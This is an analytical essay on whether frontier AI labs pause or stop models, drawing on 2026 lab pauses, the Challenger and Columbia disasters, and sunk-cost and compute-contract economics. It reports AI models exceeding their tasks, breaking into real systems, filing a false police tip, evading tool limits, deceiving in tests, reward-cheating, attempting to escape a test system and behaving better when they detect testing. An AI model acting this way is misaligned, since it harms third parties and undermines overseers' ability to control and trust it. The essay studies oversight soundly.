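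Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions during security tests. In response, the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 1 September, but that some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

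At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

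This was a loss for OpenAI, which expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released the week before, as Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

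Anthropic delayed an earlier stage. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, while its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

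In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training, for two weeks | Other development |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside security tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Less risky training |
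| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of other GPT-6 models; work on later ones |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Sales of current models; research |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Other uses of the model |

The companies made the autumn decisions themselves. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls OpenAI's choice "seemingly unilateral" and gives the company a fair bit of credit. But he argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The hypothetical lab that counted only half of the harm is one reason to agree with him.

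### How well the models fit

Amodei's essay reads like the work of a rational actor. He names a goal, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and settles on a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) made a similar argument with numbers: if the chance of things going well is about 80% when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when someone else gets there first, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but every lab can assume the 80% figure applies to itself. The essay is also weak evidence of how the company reached its decision, because an organization that had bargained for weeks or stumbled into a delay would still publish a list of reasons.

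Another commenter suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, so that the "delay" was a natural gap between runs. This would fit the garbage-can model of decision-making, since a solution people already wanted to announce would have happened to coincide with a gap in the schedule. There is no direct evidence for it. Someone replied that a false claim this public would probably lead to a whistleblower. That is reasonable, but a whistleblower would need a clear lie to expose, and an optimistic description of a scheduling gap may not be one.

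Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work is a better example from the summer of a solution that came before its problem. Anthropic presented the transfers as part of its response to the incidents, but Nolan reports that they began in April, three months before the company disclosed the incidents. The garbage can theory isn't the only explanation. Anthropic had also revealed in April that its Mythos model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, which was reason enough to want more security engineers.

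Routines explain some of what the labs set up afterwards. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert its security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically. Previously, a model kept running unless somebody intervened. The change matters most in the conditions Hobbhahn describes, because the system will pause even if an overloaded team never gets round to the alert. It works only if the monitor detects the behaviour.

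GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. A "bar" sounds like a routine, a score that a model either reaches or doesn't. If OpenAI fixed the score before it saw the results, the decision was close to automatic. If its leaders saw the results and then argued about whether they were good enough, the outcome depended on who those leaders were, and another group might have released the model with a warning. Jain's public explanation fits both. The difference matters for predicting the next case, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already criticized the summer pauses as hard to predict. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

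Bargaining is the hardest to see from outside because companies rarely publish their internal arguments. Anthropic's security drive must have involved some, since its product teams stopped developing new features and the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could go back. The delay became public eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The announcement could have worried new shareholders or reassured them, so the timing doesn't show whether there was an argument or who won it.

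Hobbhahn's picture of agents that misbehave regularly, but never badly enough to justify stopping, was too pessimistic about 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its training because of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic delayed a run without an incident to prompt it. Both companies did this while employees across the industry were saying in a petition that no lab could slow down alone.

### How much a pause covers

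These cases meet most of the earlier conditions for a decision. The difficult condition is again whether the decision changed the outcome. It clearly did for GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public never got. Whether it also changed how much control people have over AI in general depends on what the pause covered.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research doesn't stop. Staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, and the run that starts in January will presumably produce a better model than the one that would have started in November.

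The 14-day wait would delay AI progress more than the six weeks would, because it applies again to every new frontier model and interrupts the step in which one model helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

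These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, by a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. They also measure only lost time. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment during the six weeks, and if that work prevents the theft of the model's weights, it will be worth far more than three days. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

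Labs do make discrete decisions to hold back, but so far these have covered particular releases, tests and training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release, so a model could fall short of the safeguards for public release and still be used to develop its successor. In *AI 2027*, worried researchers ask their committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Of the decisions made in 2026, Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to that, but it covers one kind of work and expires whether or not anybody has found a problem.

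## Whether warning signs come to be treated as normal

People who can stop a model will do so only if they think something is wrong with it, and their idea of what counts as wrong can change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed. If this happened at a frontier lab, its leaders could keep the power to stop a model but no longer see a reason to use it.

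### The seals on the space shuttle

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, one as a backup, and the designers did not intend for gas to damage either.

According to Vaughan, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, went through much the same steps each time they found damage. Someone reported an anomaly, engineers analysed it and explained why the joint would still hold, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The damage they had just accepted then became the standard for judging the next case.

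| When | What engineers found | How they explained it | What NASA accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, pressure opened the joint slightly instead of tightening it | The gap was small and the backup ring would hold | The design, with minor changes |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring | There were holes in the putty that shielded the ring | More flights, with the putty applied differently |
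| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test | Some erosion on future flights |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot showed that gas had got past the first ring in two joints | Such cold weather was very rare in Florida | Gas getting past the first ring |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, gas had burned through one ring and damaged its backup | The first ring had never sealed properly, and the leak test had missed it | A formal block on launches, which a manager waived for each later flight |

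These explanations were based on real engineering, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out. But by 1984 the engineers were mostly asking whether erosion would stay under a limit, and no longer why the rings eroded at all. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings weren't designed to erode, so erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred". The ring that burned through in April 1985 lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed limit, although it was in a different kind of joint.

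### The meeting on the eve of the launch

The forecast for 28 January was well below freezing. The evening before, 34 people from Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed it by telephone. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. NASA's managers asked for the evidence, and it looked weak. Gas had got past a ring on that flight, but also on one at 75°F, so cold didn't obviously make a difference.

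The engineers had compared only flights with damaged rings. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody had put them together for the meeting.

During a half-hour break that Thiokol's side had asked for, a senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including the vice-president, then agreed to recommend launching. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm no to launching below 53°F turned into the much vaguer idea that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness".

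A supporter of the decision view can point out that this meeting meets all four conditions for a decision. The people in it had options, authority and a date, and if they had said no, *Challenger* would not have flown that morning. A supporter of the drift view can reply that earlier approvals had already biased the meeting toward launching. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe, after they had spent years explaining why damaged rings were acceptable.

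Both are right about the launch, but a decision not to launch would have left the same O-rings in the boosters. In August 1985 Thiokol had set up a team to fix the seals, and a delay might have given the team enough time. Or the shuttle might have flown with the same seals on another cold morning the following winter. The meeting decided what happened to this crew, but it's less clear whether NASA would have avoided losing a shuttle if the meeting had gone the other way.

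### Did the managers know?

Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. According to Psych Safety, a website on workplace safety, her main aim was to refute the simpler account given by the commission and the press, in which managers under pressure to keep to the schedule knowingly overrode their engineers.

Vaughan found that managers reported the erosion openly in launch reviews, that waivers were an ordinary part of NASA's procedure, and that the engineers who objected on the last night had supported earlier launches. If managers had been gambling, one would expect them to have hidden the damage and engineers to have protested for years. Engineers and managers had both become convinced that it was safe to fly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as calling this "an incremental descent into poor judgment".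 NASA had also postponed this launch several times already, most recently the day before, which would be odd if its managers had been willing to risk lives to save a day.

There is also good evidence against Vaughan's explanation. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a seal failure could kill people. The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers made the company's final decision without the engineers, and the NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. Vaughan's explanation is therefore more convincing for the years up to early 1985 than for that night's meeting. It is also hard to establish what people were thinking that night, since most of the evidence is testimony they gave after seven people had died. The two accounts can both be partly true, because someone who already thinks the risk is acceptable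 is easier to pressure.

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in a similar way on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Under NASA's rules, nothing was supposed to hit the shuttle, but investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable photographs. Managers had come to think of foam loss as a repair job between flights. When engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, managers turned them down.

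### Pressure towards the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why careful people might end up taking such risks. In his model, work has to stay within three limits. The firm fails if the work costs too much, the staff can't keep up if it takes too much effort, and there is an accident if it becomes too careless. Managers push to cut costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards an accident. People feel these pressures every day, but they may not know how close an accident is.

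Backup systems can make this worse. When people skip one safeguard, nothing goes wrong because the others still work, so they conclude they can do without it. Eventually an ordinary slip causes a disaster. Rasmussen thought that if that slip hadn't happened, another would probably have had the same effect later. This is the erosion-and-trigger view applied to a workplace.

A lab team might start by reading all of its AI agents' logs to look for bad behaviour, then cut the number it reads by a fifth every three months to save time. After two years it would be reading about 17% of them, without anyone on the team having done anything reckless. It would also find fewer problems because it was reading fewer logs, so the agents would appear to be getting safer.

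Rasmussen's model is more of a picture than a tested theory. It doesn't predict how fast work moves towards an accident, or when pressure from regulators or frightened managers will be strong enough to stop that movement.

### What people learn from near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this process with experiments on near-misses, events in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants in the first experiment rated the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same choices in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and more highly than after a failure.

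Dillon and Tinsley next asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier drives that had turned out well. People who had read it were more likely to choose the risky drive and felt it was less dangerous. A third experiment supported this explanation. The participants included students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors.

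The extra paragraph shouldn't have mattered much, because everyone already had the failure data. Real organizations rarely know the true failure rate, so a safe outcome gives them some information, but less than it seems to. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99^24, or 79%, at the engineers' rate and almost 100% at the managers' rate, so the safe flights did little to show who was right.

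The effect may not extend to every kind of risk. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they were uncertain what others would do, but did not change how people valued insurance on their own. This laboratory insurance game and the rover game are both very different from an engineer examining a burnt seal.

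### The advantage of hindsight

After an accident, each earlier compromise looks like a step towards it. If a hundred firms relax a safety rule and five of them have an accident, investigators will find a relaxed rule in all five cases. To know whether relaxing the rule was dangerous, they would also need the accident rate at firms that kept it. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA accepted anomalies in many of those parts that never caused a disaster.

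Vaughan tried to avoid the problem by reconstructing what people at NASA knew at each point. The loss of *Columbia* seven years after her book came out is some evidence that she had identified a real process, but it involved the same agency and the same kind of vehicle. It is safer to set the conditions before looking for cases. A case at a lab counts as normalization of deviance only if the lab knows about a departure from its standards, the departure happens again, and the lab explains it and then loosens the standard. If the lab tightens the standard, the case counts against the thesis.

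### Warning signs at the labs

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude models had run commands on other people's servers, sent a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

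Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out making purchases and entering personal data but didn't cover forms. On 18 July, it submitted a tip on a police page about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police roughly nine days later. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

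Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It considered them much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September, and said they had minimal effect. Standards could start to slip this way if each new incident only has to be less serious than the last. But Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it had described. On the conditions above, this response counts against normalization.

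A long delay in finding an incident is a different problem from treating warning signs as normal, because people can't get used to something they haven't seen. NASA's engineers took the boosters apart after each flight and measured the O-rings, but Anthropic has sometimes not looked in the right place. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), its models broke into real systems during tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it disclosed a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. For seven months, the January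 incident was missing from the record people used to judge the tests' safety.

Anthropic's training provides better evidence for the thesis. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said the models in the July incidents had interpreted evidence in ways that suited them and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the safety documents for earlier models. By the spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This fits Rasmussen's model well, since people were under pressure to move quickly and nothing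 had obviously gone wrong.

The dismissed flags may have mattered, because when Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tried to break out of a simulated test system and attack others. But the company had acted before the July incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and restored the faulty ones only after they were fixed. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

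The UK's AI Security Institute also tightened its rules after Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then standard in its security tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for the second time since July. Google's response is harder to judge. Its Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

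The closest match to the O-ring pattern concerns models that can tell when they are being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognized the scenarios as tests. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company as saying it did "not trust it to be representative" of what the model would do in a real emergency. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also reasoned about whether it was being tested and behaved somewhat better when it suspected so. Upstox reported that this time Anthropic didn't think the problem was preventing it from learning about important faults.

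A known problem came back, and Anthropic explained why it considered this acceptable. It cited better tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings, and observations of real use, and these may be good reasons. The two statements also aren't strictly comparable, since one is about a single set of tests and the other is about all the evidence on a model. Anthropic doesn't seem to have written a looser standard, so the case meets only part of the test for normalization. A case would meet the full test if a lab began approving models based on tests it would once have rejected.

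Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have more reason to announce a stricter rule than a looser one. It also covers little more than a year, while almost nine years passed between NASA's first bad test and the accident. And the labs have had a lot of outside attention, whereas NASA's engineers dealt with eroded rings for years with hardly anyone outside watching. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call the public reaction fierce, even though the harm was fairly small.

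Labs could also become more relaxed about risk without changing any written rule. Before any of the incidents above, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". If later reports repeat the phrase, readers will need to check whether Anthropic has better evidence of safety or has begun to use "very low" for a higher risk.

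Even a stricter rule may be weakened by exceptions. In July 1985, NASA formally blocked launches over the damaged seals, then waived the block for every flight. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep security tests off the internet by default, but it allows exceptions for tests that need a connection. A few exceptions, each with its own safeguards, would be reasonable. If most tests came to rely on exceptions, the labs would have repeated what NASA did with its waivers.

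## Whether past spending makes it harder to stop

A lab's leaders may recognize a warning sign and still carry on because they have already spent so much. Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and say it should be ignored when deciding whether to continue, because it is gone either way. Only future costs and benefits should count. If finishing a project will cost $4 million and bring in $3 million, the lab should stop, even if it has already spent $100 million.

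Stopping can have costs too, though. If the company has to pay a cancellation fee of 2, finishing loses 1 and stopping loses 2, so it should finish. The same is true for any fee above 1. More generally, finishing is better whenever *B* − *C* is greater than −*X*, where *B* is the future benefit, *C* is the cost of finishing and *X* is any cost that the company pays only if it stops.

A bill that a company must pay whether it continues or stops shouldn't affect that choice, just as a sunk cost shouldn't, even if the bill isn't due for years. Suppose a lab has signed a contract for $10 billion of chips and must pay whether or not it uses them. A training run on those chips would cost another $1 billion and bring in $6 billion. The lab should have refused to sign, because it could see that the whole plan would lose $5 billion. After signing, it loses $5 billion if it trains the model and $10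 billion if the chips sit idle, so it trains the model. This is lock-in, in which leaving a course costs so much that staying is rational, even if another course would have been better at the start.

### What people do in experiments

Psychologists have mostly studied escalation of commitment, putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive at a company with two divisions. Half chose which division would get $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. The table gives the average amount that went to the division chosen the first time.

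| Who made the first choice | Division had done badly | Division had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Students gave the most money to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. The size of the sunk cost can't explain the difference, because the same $10 million had already been spent in all four groups. Staw concluded that the students were trying to justify their first choice.

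In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly assigned 60 people buying theatre season tickets to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used about 3.3. The groups did not clearly differ in the second half.

They also asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had already brought out a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget and the plane was 90% complete, 85% of people said they would spend the last million. Only 17% said they would spend a million to start the same plane from scratch.

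But only the first group was paying for a nearly finished plane. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) separated the effects of past spending and project completion, and found that people responded much more to completion. That isn't necessarily an error, because a nearly complete project usually costs less to finish.

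Later results are mixed. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of 166 samples, found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility tended to increase escalation. Klein and colleagues (2014) asked thousands of people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather, and found that having paid for the ticket made them slightly more willing to go. Friedman and colleagues (2007) found only a "small and erratic" effect in a computer game about digging for treasure. The sunk-cost error probably exists, but it is weaker and less reliable than the question about the plane suggests.

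### Large technology projects

Mark Keil and colleagues surveyed auditors of computer systems for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000). Their answers suggested that 30–40% of software projects involve some escalation. Of the explanations tested, the tendency to continue a project that seems nearly complete best distinguished projects that escalated from those that didn't. But the auditors judged projects after the fact and may have remembered the troubled ones more easily.

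Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, and Alexander Budzier (2011) found that 1,471 computing projects went over budget by 27% on average. About one in six overran by an average of 200%. These figures are weaker evidence of escalation than they look, since a project can also overrun because its first estimate was too low. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the overrun to optimism and to sponsors who understate costs to win approval. Finishing a half-built bridge may also be the right choice, even if starting it was a mistake.

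The pressure to finish a nearly complete project could be a particular problem in AI. If a training run costs $1 billion and testers find signs of misalignment when it is 90% complete, finishing costs only another $100 million. But most of the danger from the model still lies ahead, because nobody has put it to use yet. The less it costs to finish, the stronger the case for finishing looks to a reviewer who considers only that cost, even though stopping could still prevent all of that danger.

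### Four forces that keep a project going

When people say that a company has spent too much to stop, they may mean any of four things:

| Force | Why the company carries on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost error | Stopping would make past spending feel wasted | Reviewers who consider only future costs |
| Protection of reputation | Its leaders would have to admit a mistake | New leaders, or credit for stopping |
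| Contractual obligation | It owes money even if it stops | An exit clause, or another use for what it bought |
| Lock-in through dependence | It, its customers or its suppliers can't easily manage without the project | Alternatives that still work |

Of these reasons for carrying on, only the sunk-cost error is plainly a mistake. An executive can have good reason to carry on to protect their reputation, even if it harms the company. Contracts and dependence can also make carrying on sensible for the company when it is bad for everyone else.

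Past spending doesn't seem to be the main reason labs keep going. Many of the investors who bought shares in Anthropic's stock market debut presumably had no earlier stake to protect. They expected future profits, which a lab would want even if it had spent nothing so far.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company had already spent most of what the model cost to develop. The model was nearly ready for sale, the stage at which the experiments suggest people would press on. OpenAI also admitted publicly that the model had fallen short. So in this case, neither the sunk-cost error nor a wish to protect its reputation kept the company from stopping. But OpenAI had other new models to sell, so giving up this one was easier than giving up its only product would have been.

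Reputation may matter more when leaders have to abandon a whole strategy. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw and colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to recognize bad loans after senior managers left. New managers can gain by blaming their predecessors, so the finding doesn't show that the old managers were deceiving themselves.

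Anthropic's founders are likely to stay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board, so people who didn't choose the original strategy could still overrule it. Reputation can also favour stopping, since a company that presents itself as careful can benefit from a well-timed delay.

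### What AI companies have promised to pay

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the filing for its stock market listing, as amended on 2 November 2026. Nearly all of this was for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for something the supplier has not yet delivered (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). Most of the $895.4 billion is therefore not a sunk cost. How much it binds Anthropic depends on what the company would still owe if it stopped.

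Anthropic could avoid some of its spending commitments if it paused. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion falls under agreements that a party can end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier getting finance. But Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much computing it uses, with some exceptions. One exception, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), is a serious breach that the supplier fails to put right, which would not cover Anthropic's own decision to pause.

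A contract's headline value can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of leaving. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion after giving notice, a twelfth of the headline value.

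A commitment can also be harder to leave than it looks. An August 2026 analysis by the *Wall Street Journal* found that nine large technology companies had about $3 trillion of commitments, mostly related to AI, that they had not yet recorded on their balance sheets. One of the companies, Meta, had agreed to rent a huge data centre in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20. It had also promised to make up bondholders' losses if it left before the 20 years were over, so it could still owe money if it left after the first four.

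OpenAI's position is harder to judge. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts, but the public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of them. OpenAI can, however, revise its spending plans, and it wouldn't owe the planned amounts if it did. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and a July presentation gave $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The two figures may not cover the same things.

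Companies also have a good reason to sign multi-year computing deals early. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss partly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than computing under multi-year deals. Amodei said at a conference in 2025 that the company tries to limit the risk of overcommitting by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Each contract was signed on a particular date by someone who could have refused, so it would count as a decision, though the signers were presumably thinking about chip supply rather than control of AI.

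### What else the chips could do

The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computing power, but the reported terms don't oblige it to use that computing power to train a more capable model. Anthropic has software that moves work between chips and cloud providers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic could use the same capacity to test models, study alignment or serve existing models to customers.

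This makes a pause much cheaper than the size of the contracts suggests. In the earlier example, the lab lost $5 billion more by leaving its chips idle than by training a model. If it could earn $4 billion by using them to serve existing models, pausing would cost only $1 billion more than training. A modest risk of a costly accident would then justify the pause.

However, existing models may not need all that capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If all research stopped, customers would have to use about five times as much computing as they do now to take up the spare capacity, assuming the same cost per unit of work. Many customers can leave with little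 or no notice, and might if a rival released a better model. The chips would be useful for alignment research, but that research wouldn't directly bring in money to pay for them.

Anthropic's funding adds some pressure, because Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A pause in training wouldn't necessarily make Anthropic miss a target, since it could keep selling its current models, but a long pause while rivals kept training would be riskier.

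### How long a lab could afford to wait

Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before each launch. A rough version is possible for Anthropic. A 10 November amendment to its IPO filing raised its total compute commitments to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). If the payments are spread evenly, about $17 billion falls due in 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion, which would cover those 90 days of payments several times over, even without any sales.

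A pause of several years would be much harder. The commitments through the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion. About $381 billion of that is due in the 39 months after September 2027, or roughly $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company needs to keep growing, find more investors or renegotiate to pay for these commitments and its other costs. A decade-long slowdown of the kind proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* would therefore need some arrangement for the contracts as well as the chips.

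The delays of autumn 2026 fit this calculation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while seeking money from investors, disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month in training a new model. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but in November it did. These cases are good evidence that heavy commitments don't prevent short delays, but they don't help much in predicting what a lab would do if a delay had to last three years.

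### When other people depend on it

Dependence on a technology, unlike a contract, can keep growing for as long as people use it. In a 1989 paper on competing technologies, the economist Brian Arthur showed how this can produce lock-in. If each person who adopts a technology makes it more useful to the next, a few early choices can settle which technology wins, even if a rival would have been better in the long run. Paul David's well-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned that layout because employers had it, which gave employers a reason to keep buying it.

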